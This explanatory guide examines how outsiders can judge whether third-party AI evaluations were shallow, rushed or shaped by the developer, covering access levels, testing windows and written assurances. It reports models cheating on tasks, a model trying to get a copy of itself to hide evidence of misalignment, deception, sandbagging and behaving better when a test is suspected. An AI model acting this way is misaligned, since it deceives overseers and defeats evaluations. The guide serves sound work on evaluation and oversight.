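# How outsiders can tell whether a third-party AI evaluation was shallow, rushed or shaped by the developer

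## What is a third-party AI evaluation, and how can it fail?

A third-party AI evaluation is a test of an AI model, or of a company's safety practices, by an organisation other than the developer. Some evaluators look for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks. Others study propensities (what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it could do) or attack the safeguards meant to prevent misuse. Developers run all these kinds of tests themselves. They invite outsiders partly for expertise they lack and partly for protection "against self-confirmation", as OpenAI put it in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025).

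Third-party AI evaluation is a recent practice, and OpenAI has supported outside testing before release only since GPT-4, in 2023. METR, the nonprofit that ran some of those early tests, later asked people not to call them audits. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes its work on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude as informal pilots, conducted entirely under a non-disclosure agreement, with no formal commitment that the findings would affect a release and without the access needed for a proper evaluation. By October 2026, companies were making public promises about outside scrutiny. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) cites a White House accord whose signatories pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

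### Who does the testing

METR measures what AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer) can do unaided, and studies whether their developers could lose control of them. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. SecureBio tests models' knowledge of biology, for example with its Virology Capabilities Test. Transluce, another nonprofit, builds tools for examining how models behave and what goes on inside them.

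Governments also carry out some evaluations. The UK's AI Security Institute set out its priorities in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*: chemical, biological and cyber misuse, agents that act without supervision, effects on society, and the strength of safeguards. Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), concentrates on national security.

Nearly all third-party evaluations depend on an invitation from the developer. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 model evaluations between March 2023 and September 2026 and marks 12 of them as partnerships with the developer. The other three concerned DeepSeek and Qwen models, Chinese systems that anyone can download. Evaluators can't get an unreleased American model that way. "Companies are voluntarily giving access to their private models," the former METR researcher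 Lawrence Chan told Axios for *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. There are few legal duties. California requires large developers to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments. The European Union's code of practice for the most capable models, which companies sign voluntarily, calls for external evaluation in many cases.

### One evaluation from start to finish

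In June 2026 METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. It is a good example because METR was unusually open about the conditions of the evaluation.

Once invited, an evaluator signs a contract with the developer. METR worked under what it called a standard non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements with outside testers, which treat an unreleased model's outputs as confidential and require OpenAI's review and written approval before a tester publishes research. OpenAI offers all its assessors money or free use of its models, and says this compensation doesn't depend on the results. METR accepts only the free use.

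Then the evaluator gets the model, or something close to it. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, during training. An evaluator who starts early may test a checkpoint that differs from the version the public later uses. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) received the final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, apparently one without the usual restraints. It could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning text that a model writes before its answer and that companies often hide from ordinary users. That is more than black-box access, which only allows an evaluator to send inputs and read outputs. OpenAI added a setup guide and updated answers to a questionnaire about risk.

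METR restricts access to information about unreleased models even among its own staff. According to its *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the researchers on an evaluation can see the model's outputs, and everyone refers to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda".

The AI Security Institute tests models in several ways. Its staff give a model large sets of questions and mark the answers with software, and they have agents attempt practice hacking problems. They also have experts probe the model by hand, and they run trials that compare people who have the model's help with people who have only a tool such as a search engine. With every method, much of the work goes into elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do. An evaluator may rewrite the prompts, give the model tools, let it try many times, train it further or break its safeguards.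 After poor elicitation, a low score could mean that the model is weak or that the tester asked badly, and readers can't tell which from the score alone.

METR's main measurement is the time horizon, which is the length of software task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, which made its time horizon hard to measure. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. When METR counted such attempts as failures, the time horizon was about 11 hours, with a plausible range of 5 to 40. Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with a range of 13 to 11,400. METR called none of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, relying on the long-term trend and on other benchmark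 scores that OpenAI had supplied.

The company sees the findings before they are published. For example, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post. METR said it did not change its conclusions, takeaways or tone in response to their review, and it called such checks for leaked trade secrets very reasonable. But it also said that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust oversight.

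METR published its findings on its own website, but the public often sees an outside test mainly through the system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, for example, opens with Anthropic's own summary of the pre-release evaluations. When a system card includes outside work, the developer usually writes the summary and can reduce a month of testing to a paragraph.

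Some outside assessments don't involve new tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, distinguishes between assessors who check the developer's own work, assessors who apply their own methods, and specialists who add to the company's internal effort. When OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models, it asked outsiders to review its methods and results but not to repeat the experiments, reasoning that few organisations outside the big laboratories could have run them. That choice is defensible, but a hurried reader can easily mistake "external experts reviewed our testing" for the stronger claim that "external experts tested the model".

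### Shallow, rushed and captured

A shallow evaluation is one with too little access, time or effort to find the problem it was meant to look for. For example, a company might ask an evaluator whether its chatbot could help someone make a chemical weapon, and provide the public version, with its filters on, for two months. The chatbot refuses all 400 of the evaluator's questions, and the evaluator reports that it gave no meaningful help. The report is accurate, but the evaluator has tested only the filters. The evaluator still knows almost nothing about what the model would tell someone who got past them, and two more months of the same testing would add little.

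A rushed evaluation falls short because the evaluator had too little time. Suppose another evaluator has full access and forty good tasks, each of which takes a day to run and an afternoon to check. The model arrives on Monday and the company wants results by Friday. The staff run a dozen tasks once each and only skim the logs, so they miss a fault in their own software that cuts the model off halfway through, and the model scores poorly. Another two weeks would have been enough to prevent this. For comparison, the AI Security Institute planned one to two weeks for a light, automated round, from start to written report, and several weeks of testing for its deepest assessments.

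Neither evaluator did anything dishonest. Each may even have listed all the limits, and someone may then have cut the list when condensing the report.

An evaluation is captured when the interests of the company being evaluated shape its scope, conduct or published findings, whether or not anyone intends it. For example, an evaluator with full access and plenty of time finds that a model sometimes deletes records of its own mistakes. The company's reviewer correctly points out that this happened only in artificial settings and suggests moving the finding to an appendix. The evaluator, who hopes to test the next model too, decides that the finding is a little thin for the summary and moves it. The company then quotes the summary. Nobody has lied and each step is defensible, but the evaluator might well have left equally thin evidence in the summary if it had favored the company.

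METR disclosed a milder case of this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a joint assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR wrote that it depends on good working relationships with companies, and that this affected both the design of the exercise and smaller judgement calls. It set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, the passages companies wanted removed. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions, and dropping a weak, marginal claim is ordinary good editing, but an outsider cannot check whether METR would also have dropped a flattering claim of the same quality.

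The failures also reinforce one another. Chan told Axios that short testing windows and limited access are "downstream" of the evaluators' reliance on voluntary cooperation. An evaluator who depends on the developer for future access is poorly placed to insist on more time.

### No evidence of danger, and evidence of no danger

All three failures tend to produce false negatives, in which the evaluation misses a problem that exists. The Frontier Model Forum lists "treating absence of evidence as evidence of absence" among the reasoning errors that reviewers of safety arguments should catch. The less likely the test was to find a problem, the more serious this error is.

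A little arithmetic makes this concrete. Let *p* be the chance, before any test, that a model has some dangerous ability, and let *d* be the chance that the test would detect the ability if it were there. Assume the test never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance that the ability is there anyway is

*p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)].

A reader might start out thinking there is a 20 percent chance that a model has a certain capability. If the test would catch that capability nine times in ten, a clean result lowers the chance to about 2 percent. If the test would catch it only twice in ten, a clean result lowers the chance only to about 17 percent. Evaluators using either test could publish the same sentence, "we found no evidence of this capability". The tests differ in *d*, the probability that they would catch the capability if the model had it. Hardly anyone can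 state *d* exactly, but access, time and elicitation are the best public clues to it.

The AI Security Institute has acknowledged that evaluators are far from a high *d*. It wrote that the science was too young for outside tests to certify a system as safe, and that it had a long way to go before it could claim to draw out nearly everything a determined user might. It had also found that performance varies greatly between areas of cyber security, so a poor score in one is weak evidence about the others. That account dates from before February 2025, and both methods and models have advanced since. Some models now recognise when they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness and can make their behaviour in tests unrepresentative.

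For this reason, METR wrote in the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation that it might worry more if later models looked much cleaner, because they could have learned to avoid detection. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and hid misbehaviour fairly openly, and METR took some comfort in OpenAI having caught the incidents and passed them on.

### What an outsider can inspect

People outside the company and the evaluator will rarely see the logs or the full contract. They do have some things to go on:

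- The evaluator's own report, where one exists. METR listed what OpenAI had supplied for GPT-5.6 Sol and put a note on independence above the findings.
- The system card, which a reader can compare with that report for anything missing or softened.
- Dates: when access began, when the model came out, when the findings appeared. The start of access is the one most worth having.
- Contract terms that either side has disclosed, such as OpenAI's excerpts, or METR's statement that any company could have left its 2026 pilot silently.
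- Disclosures about money and staff. METR names many of its donors. Anthropic announced that it would pay the consultancy Accenture to evaluate it, and conceded that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, used biographies on the evaluators' own websites to trace people who had moved between these organisations, their funders and OpenAI.
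- Public disputes. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two unnamed people who said that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. The month before, Anthropic's chief executive had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control".

An evaluator's silence is much harder to interpret. OpenAI's excerpts make the terms of the agreement themselves confidential, so an evaluator who doesn't mention them may not be allowed to. METR limits knowledge of its testing schedules, and of which developer it is working with, to the staff involved. It also warns employees against confirming that they lack access to a model, since outsiders could then work out by elimination which models they do have. If a new model comes out and METR publishes nothing about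 it, an outsider can't tell whether METR tested it, declined to test it or was never asked.

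## What was the evaluator allowed to see and test?

A test's chance of catching a problem depends heavily on what the developer lets the evaluator see. Some evaluators get little more than the access a customer has, while others read the model's private reasoning and question the people who built it. A reader who knows how much access the evaluator had can often tell, before looking at any results, which problems the test could not have found.

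### The argument against black-box testing

A year after METR's 2023 pilots with GPT-4 and Claude, there was little public sign that any evaluator had received much special access since. Google was fairly open about the access it gave outside groups to Gemini 1.5 Pro. They could use a February 2024 checkpoint through a chat window and an API (a connection that lets software send the model questions), and could turn the safety filters down or off. But a model trained to refuse certain requests will still refuse them with the filters off.

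Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argued for much deeper access. An evaluator with black-box access can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, and will try the ones that occur to it. It can find failures this way, but no finite number of queries can show that there are none. It also can't study the system's parts separately, so it may not know whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter in front of it. They compared black-box evaluation to judging software without reading or changing its source code.

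They proposed two remedies, white-box access and "outside-the-box" access. With white-box access, an evaluator can inspect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), activations (the values it computes as it runs) and gradients (which show how small changes would alter the output). The evaluator can also fine-tune the model, meaning train it further. Outside-the-box access covers documents, data, code and the company's own test results. To support the case for white-box access, they pointed out that some of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 began on open models, where researchers had full access, and then worked on the closed ones too. Other researchers had found that fine-tuning on a few harmful examples could undo almost all of a language model's safety training.

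The case for deeper access was weaker for some techniques than for others. Casper and colleagues granted that gradients help more with image models than with text, and that prompts written by people were among the best attacks on language models. Three of them worked at Apollo Research, an evaluator that stood to gain from deeper access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) partly defends black-box testing, as the minimum for an informative audit. Black-box testing carries less risk than deeper access, works whatever is inside the system, and shows how the system would behave in practice. That last advantage has shrunk now that some models can recognise when they are being tested.

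*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, December 2025) comes closest to testing the argument directly. Sandbagging is when a model conceals what it can do. One team prepared five models. Two had learned to underperform on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other three were honest, but the team could give them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead investigators. A second team had to work out which models were sandbagging.

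The investigators first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, vary the prompts and use probes, which are small classifiers that check a model's activations for signs of deception. They judged only one of the five models correctly, missing a sandbagger and accusing all three honest models. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they judged two of the five correctly, which is still worse than guessing. Training on a single correct worked example from the test restored full performance in every sandbagger. But it sometimes raised the honest models' scores too, so a higher score after training didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

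This experiment was small, with one team of investigators, and a model that had its own reasons for hiding an ability might resist retraining more than these did. Still, the results support Casper and colleagues' view that black-box testing is weak and fine-tuning is useful. They give less support to the case for examining a model's internals, because the probes correctly flagged one sandbagger but the double negatives triggered them too.

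Companies have since granted some of the access the 2024 critics asked for. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR their most capable internal models, with raw chains of thought and a good deal of non-public information. METR called this access unprecedented in its *Progress Report* (2026). Google DeepMind (2025) agreed to share proprietary models, data and ideas with the UK's AI Security Institute, though earlier that year Google had given the institute Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it. Companies have mostly kept model internals closed to outside evaluators. As of January 2026, no outside evaluator was known to have tried full white-box access on a closed model.

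### What counts as "appropriate" access

That last finding comes from Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice must give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, but the Code doesn't specify what that means in practice. To make the term more precise, Charnock and colleagues divide it into access to the model, information about the model, and time.

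They grade access to the model as none before release, black-box, grey-box or white-box. Grey-box access gives evaluators a limited view inside the model, such as the probability it gave to each word it might have written, and lets them fine-tune it. They divide information into four kinds (training data, deployment settings, the company's own test results and safety measures) and grade each as minimal, substantial or comprehensive. For the company's own tests, for example, a minimal disclosure only states the results, a substantial one describes the methods and sample sizes, and a comprehensive one includes full reports and transcripts.

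They then combined these into three access levels and matched each to a standard in the Code.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Standard in the Code | Might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries before release, including checkpoints, a version without refusal training, raw chain of thought and filters that can be switched off | System prompt, outline of training topics, statements about internal tests, details of safeguards | "Best practice" | Minor updates and low-risk models |
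| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, control over how the model picks its words, output probabilities and filter responses | Adds tool settings and detailed internal test methods | "The state of the art" | Significant jumps in capability |
| AL3 | Adds activations, gradients, fully customised training and direct access to the filters | Adds dataset contents, full internal test reports and rules on staff access | "More innovative" | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result |

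Charnock and colleagues call their lowest access level, AL1, "black-box", but they include raw chain of thought and a version of the model without refusals, which the term doesn't ordinarily cover. Two reports can therefore both describe "black-box access" when one evaluator had the same access as a customer and the other could read the model's reasoning. The list of what the developer supplied is a better guide to the evaluator's access than the label.

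Matching the access levels to the Code is also an interpretation. Charnock and colleagues worked from public information, expected the standards to change, and warned that following "best practice" may not be enough to comply. They thought companies could clearly provide AL2, because it is unlikely to pose significant security risks and existing safeguards can probably handle any that remain. Parts of it also had precedents, since OpenAI had offered outsiders fine-tuning and output probabilities in 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic had also given the British and American government institutes several versions of their safeguards, along with documented weaknesses and filter scores. That help was for testing the safeguards, so a company may open up its filters well before it opens up the model.

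Generous access of one kind doesn't make up for a lack of another. An evaluator that had the whole training dataset but couldn't inspect the model's internals could still miss a backdoor, a hidden trigger that changes the model's behaviour. If the developer shared every document but allowed only a few days, the evaluator would not have time to read them all.

### What each step of access adds

The public interface shows what an ordinary user can get from the finished product. Evaluators who test only a special laboratory version can miss a filter that fails or a tool that gives the released model new abilities. But the public interface is a poor place to look for the limits of a model's abilities, because safeguards hide them. It is also unstable. According to Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024), developers may suspend the accounts of researchers who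 probe their models, and most don't make clear when they have changed a model or its filters.

Higher usage limits let the evaluator estimate how often a model misbehaves. If it misbehaves once in 1,000 runs, an evaluator limited to 100 runs has a 90 percent chance of never seeing it. With 3,000 runs, the chance falls to 5 percent. Similarly, in OpenAI's own testing, its ChatGPT agent failed a simulated network attack in all 16 attempts, but succeeded once when OpenAI later ran the exercise 30 times.

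A version of the model without filters or refusals, often called "helpful-only", shows what the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards. Access to this version matters most on tests that the safeguarded model refuses. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 reports that when SecureBio gave the model a set of long biological tasks, the safeguarded version refused every prompt. The helpful-only version attempted them, scored 0.975 out of 1 on one design task, and did substantially better than experienced people on SecureBio's agent tests. On SecureBio's question-and-answer benchmarks, however, the safeguarded version rarely refused and scored about as well as the helpful-only version, or better.

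The helpful-only version is also the wrong one to test when an evaluator wants to know how the released model tends to behave. In Apollo Research's tests, GPT-5 acted deceptively in roughly 4 percent of runs, and its helpful-only counterpart did so in 28 percent.

Visible chain of thought helps an evaluator see why a model acted as it did. A low score may reflect a real limit, a quiet refusal or a deliberate failure, and the reasoning can show which. Apollo had rate-limited access to GPT-5's reasoning and found that the model often thought about what a "typical eval" looks like or what the grader wanted. Such thoughts were less common in runs where it acted covertly, which suggests that GPT-5 behaved somewhat better when it suspected a test. An evaluator who saw only the answers would have taken that good behaviour as typical. Even so, the reasoning may leave out the real cause of an action.

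Fine-tuning tests whether the model has an ability that it isn't showing. Without it, an evaluator can mistake a model that convincingly imitates a weaker one for a weak model, as the investigators did in the sandbagging experiment. The evaluator needs permission to train on examples from the test in question, because when Taylor and colleagues trained the sandbagging models on tasks where they were not holding back, their hidden abilities did not appear.

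Access to internals lets an evaluator look for information that the model represents but never writes down. Casper and colleagues gave the example of a chatbot that might flatter users' politics. Testers could miss this habit however many conversations they ran. But if no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether a user had claimed to be liberal or conservative, that would be good evidence that the model wasn't adjusting its answers to the claim. An evaluator without access to internals may miss a backdoor, or a deception that leaves no trace in the model's reasoning. Even with access, an evaluator may not know how to interpret the readings, as the false alarms from the probes suggest.

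Training records show whether the developer did anything that makes the other evidence misleading, such as training the model on the test questions, removing a dangerous ability so superficially that it could return, or penalising suspicious reasoning until the model stopped writing it down. Internal incident reports show how the model behaved in real use. The incidents that OpenAI shared with METR included attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR's own testing focused on capabilities and might easily have missed these attempts.

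Interviews with staff help an evaluator learn what the records leave out. When METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it asked for written assurances, then followed up in writing and by interviewing employees. A written answer can be accurate and still omit a fact that would have changed the evaluator's mind. An interviewer can ask what else was tried and how people in the company use the model. Evaluators who work inside a company for weeks can learn even more about what the records omit.

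### Assurances in place of inspection

An evaluator who can't inspect the training can ask the developer to describe it and put the answer in writing. METR did this with GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI's system card lists three assumptions that METR's conclusions depended on and summarizes what OpenAI asserted in support of each.

- Training had not made the results misleading. OpenAI asserted that it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities, and that there was no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning in its chain of thought.
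- There was no reason to expect a large jump in the model's ability to sandbag or to sabotage research. OpenAI asserted that the abilities METR measured fitted the trend in computing power used for training, and that it knew of no particular reason to think the reasoning harder to monitor than METR would assume.
- METR's results agreed with what OpenAI's researchers knew. OpenAI asserted that no known evidence directly contradicted METR's core results, and that it knew of no technique or internal tool that would drastically improve performance.

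METR could check some of this against its own data. It measured the model's time horizon at about 2 hours 15 minutes, up from an hour and a half for OpenAI's earlier o3 and in line with the long-term trend. METR also had the model's reasoning from some of its tests. An automated monitor checked 789 runs and found no clear evidence of sandbagging. When METR's staff read the reasoning, they found that it sometimes mentioned being in a test and in one case correctly named the METR task.

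METR could not use those runs to check how OpenAI had trained the model or what OpenAI's researchers knew but had not mentioned, though its conclusion depended on both. METR acknowledged that a sufficiently capable model could have undermined its tests by sandbagging. It thought this unlikely because sandbagging would have required a sudden leap in ability, which METR discounted partly because of what OpenAI had told it.

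The checklist's exact wording matters. "No direct training pressure" does not rule out indirect pressure, and a technique that improves performance a good deal may not improve it "drastically". But the public has only summaries. Lucas Sato, answering a reader on METR's behalf, wrote that METR had redacted details and specific language of the checklist from its public report, and that no redaction affected its conclusions.

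Assurances are still useful, because a company takes a greater risk by denying a problem in writing to an evaluator, when its employees know the truth, than by staying silent about it. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. But readers should treat them as testimony from the company under evaluation. In its report on a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR wrote that it had not independently verified OpenAI's statements and was assuming they were true.

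One item on that later list had become easier to check. OpenAI now said it had shared with METR any technique known to drastically improve performance, so METR could test what it received. METR did test Codex, OpenAI's software for running the model as a coding agent, and the model appeared to do worse with it than with METR's software. An assurance is more useful when the developer gives the evaluator something to test than when it only says that something is absent.

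### Why companies limit access

Companies mainly worry about leaks, and Charnock and colleagues describe several ways these could happen. An outsider who sees output probabilities can work out details of a model's size and design. Stolen notes on how to defeat a filter would help criminals, and a dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model to plan a cyberattack. Evaluators who serve several companies may also unintentionally carry know-how between them. Casper and colleagues suspected that companies also want to avoid exposing poor performance or careless risk management, which could damage their reputation and perhaps create legal liability.

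Many of the proposed safeguards come from other industries. A company can keep the weights on its own servers and run the evaluator's analyses there. It can let evaluators develop their tests on a mock model before using the real one, or have them work in a secure room on site, much as nuclear inspectors work inside plants. Temporary accounts and logs of every action limit what any one person can take away. Financial auditors already handle secrets under confidentiality rules backed by law. Casper and colleagues added that a company's own staff may be the greater danger, because rivals regularly try to hire them.

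These replies are stronger for some kinds of access than for others. OpenAI gave METR raw chain of thought and a "railfree" GPT-5.6 Sol through an API without handing over the weights, so a general appeal to security is a weak reason to refuse either. Security objections are harder to answer for activations and gradients. Casper and colleagues conceded that some combinations of internal data might let an outsider reconstruct parts of the model, and that nobody had yet designed an interface that was at once secure, flexible and comprehensive.

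Staff time is a more ordinary constraint. Anthropic has said that working with METR took significant scientific and engineering support. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation. They also recommend common terms, such as AEF-1, so that the two sides don't negotiate everything afresh. AEF-1 is a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that sets minimum operating conditions for third-party evaluations.

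Privacy-preserving technology could ease the problem for both developers and evaluators. Evaluators need to keep their test questions secret because a company that sees them could train its model on them. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a Google trial that ran the model on the test questions inside a sealed, encrypted area of a cloud computer, so that the evaluators could not see the weights and Google could not see the prompts. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* identifies the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the evaluators as AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute. An earlier trial by Anthropic and the British AI safety institute in 2024 used only public material, including the long-obsolete GPT-2.

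The trial makes progress on one problem, since a company can't prepare its model for questions it has never seen. But the evaluators still only sent prompts and read answers, and they tested Flash-Lite, one of Google's lightweight models. In principle, this kind of enclave could also run an evaluator's code on a model's internals without revealing them. That would better answer the security objection, but the pilot did not do this.

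### Matching a claim to the access behind it

Suppose a system card contains the sentence "External evaluators found that the model does not hide its intentions." What would the evaluators have needed?

An evaluator with only the public interface could catch the model in a lie if its answers contradicted its actions. Finding no lies would show only that the model's answers looked honest in the conversations tested. With higher usage limits, the evaluator could run enough tests that finding none would put a rough upper limit on how often such lies occur in tests of that kind. Access to a helpful-only version would add little, and its behaviour might not match the released model's.

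The first kind of access that bears directly on the claim is access to the raw chain of thought of the released model, or of a checkpoint very close to it. Evaluators can then compare the model's reasoning with its answers and actions, and look for signs that it recognized the test. This comparison is worth little if the developer trained the model to keep its reasoning looking clean, so evaluators would also need evidence about the training, at minimum a specific written assurance. With both, they could support a narrower claim: "in these tests, we found no sign of hidden intentions in the model's reasoning."

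The original sentence covers everything the model does, including what it never writes down and what it does when nobody seems to be testing it. Evaluators would need access to the model's internals, records of its behaviour in real use, and some way to check the developer's account of its training to come close to supporting that claim. Even with full access, present tools might not be enough to establish whether it is true. METR wrote in its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation that checking that later models haven't just learned to evade monitoring takes deep access to the company's internal systems, which traditional testing before release doesn't provide.

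Other claims need different access. Many determined attempts on the released version can provide much of the evidence that a model's safeguards block requests for help with weapons. Showing that the model lacks the knowledge to help requires at least a helpful-only version, and fine-tuning if there is any suspicion of sandbagging. If evaluators had only the released version and the company reports that the model lacks the knowledge, it has reported a refusal as an inability.

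## How long did the evaluator have?

The testing window is the time between an evaluator's first working access to a model and the deadline for the evaluator's findings. A short window lowers the chance of catching a problem, even when access is good. Michael Chen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which compiles disclosures from companies and evaluators, reports that the UK's AI Security Institute had three working days to test Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. METR had spent three weeks on GPT-5 the previous summer, according to the same paper.

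### The benchmark of 20 business days

The usual yardstick is 20 business days, or four working weeks. It appears in two documents, and both qualify it.

The AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025), the EU's voluntary code, says evaluation teams need enough time to design or adapt their tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. The time needed depends on the risk and the method, including how new the method is. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of enough time for "most systemic risks and model evaluation methods". Systemic risks are risks of very large-scale harm, such as from help with weapons or loss of control over a model.

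So 20 days is an illustration, and a company could give evaluators less time and argue that its case falls outside "most". Charnock and colleagues write at one point that the Code "requires" 20 days, which overstates the text. Signatories still have a reason to take the figure seriously, because EU regulators will assume that a company that follows the Code is complying with the AI Act, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

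The Code also lets signatories go without outside evaluators if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed, or if they searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and found nobody qualified. A company that mentions "20 business days" may therefore be describing its search for an evaluator rather than the length of the evaluation.

AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, is narrower. As quoted by Chen, it says at least 20 business days are "often necessary" to assess "substantially novel systems". This allows a shorter evaluation for a model that differs little from the last one.

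Giving an evaluator less than 20 working days does not necessarily breach either document, but the benchmark is still useful for comparison. Three working days is 15 percent of it, five is 25 percent and 15 is 75 percent.

### How to count a window

The length of METR's GPT-5 evaluation depends on which end date is used. METR received its first checkpoint on Thursday 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on Friday 1 August. OpenAI released the model on Thursday 7 August. Counting up to the release gives 20 working days, which meets the benchmark exactly. Counting to the preliminary results gives 17. METR itself described the period as "three weeks", which suggests 15.

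A few rules make windows easier to compare:

- Start when the evaluator could first use the model. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts for GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before the release, but did not say when they got access. If an evaluator's connection fails for two days, those days don't count either.
- Note any change of checkpoint. Apollo Research received one checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on Saturday 24 January 2026 and another on Monday 26 January. Results from an old checkpoint may not carry over, so the window for the newer one starts on the later date.
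- Count working days, including both the first and the last. Chen gives METR's window for o1-preview (3 to 9 September 2024) as 6 days and SecureBio's for GPT-5.5 (2 to 9 April 2026) as 8. That count leaves out one end of the o1-preview window and includes both ends of the other. Counted the same way, they come to five and six working days.
- Stop at the deadline for findings. SecureBio finished with GPT-5.5 two weeks before the system card came out on 23 April. Counting to the release would turn six working days into 15.

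Two honest accounts of how long an evaluation took can differ. OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini in April 2025, and their system card says that METR's work "spanned 15 days". METR's report says "only three weeks". Three weeks contain 15 working days, so the two may describe the same period in different units. Or the system card may count calendar days, while METR included time for analysis and writing. The window was 75 percent of the benchmark if the 15 days were working days, and about 55 percent if they were calendar days.

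### The windows on record

The dates and durations in the table below come from Chen's compilation, except those for GPT-5.6 Sol, which come from METR's report. Chen researched the compilation with Claude Opus 4.6, made spot checks and corrections, and advises readers who need certainty to check the original documents. The last two columns convert each window into working days, excluding weekends and, for o1-mini, US Labor Day. These figures are approximate where a source gave only a number of days or weeks.

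| Model and release | Evaluator | Window as disclosed | Working days | Share of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Outside groups | "A number of weeks" | Unclear | Unclear |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Outside red-teamers | About 2.5 months before release, inferred from the overall dates | Up to 50 | Up to 250% |
| o1-mini, September 2024 | METR | 28 August to 9 September | 8 | 40% |
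| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 3 to 9 September | 5 | 25% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week | 5 | 25% |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | 5 | 25% |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or three weeks | 11 or 15 | 55% or 75% |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | 15 | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AI Security Institute | Access from 22 September, a week before release | At most 5 | At most 25% |
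| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | 10 | 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AI Security Institute | 8 days from 13 November | 6 | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One week, with at least 2 to 3 days of red-teaming | 5 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AI Security Institute | 3 working days | 3 | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week | 5 | 25% |
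| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 2 to 9 April | 6 | 30% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, mid-2026 | METR | Not stated in METR's report | Unknown | Unknown |

Red-teamers attack a model to find its weaknesses, often by hand. OpenAI's red-teaming dates for GPT-4o cover the whole group, so any one red-teamer may have had much less than 2.5 months.

Every window from 2025 or 2026 with a stated length is shorter than 20 working days, and most are closer to five. But the table is a poor guide to the average, because it includes only windows that somebody disclosed. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* gives the dates but not the lengths of evaluations up to Claude Opus 5.5, in September 2026. The same is true of the 16 entries in Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming*, which run from August 2024 to July 2026.

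The unreported testing windows could be shorter or longer than those in the table. A company that allowed only three days has little reason to disclose it. But an evaluator has good reason to mention a short window when explaining why its results are weak, and may not think to mention an ample one. METR also supplies about half of the rows, so the table partly reflects its habit of reporting its conditions. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists "the resources available" among the necessary disclosures, a phrase that could cover testing time but doesn't name it.

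For the same reasons, the table can't show whether evaluation windows are generally getting shorter. A government institute had three days in 2026 and METR had three weeks in 2025, but they worked with different companies and probably ran different tests.

### What evaluators do with the time

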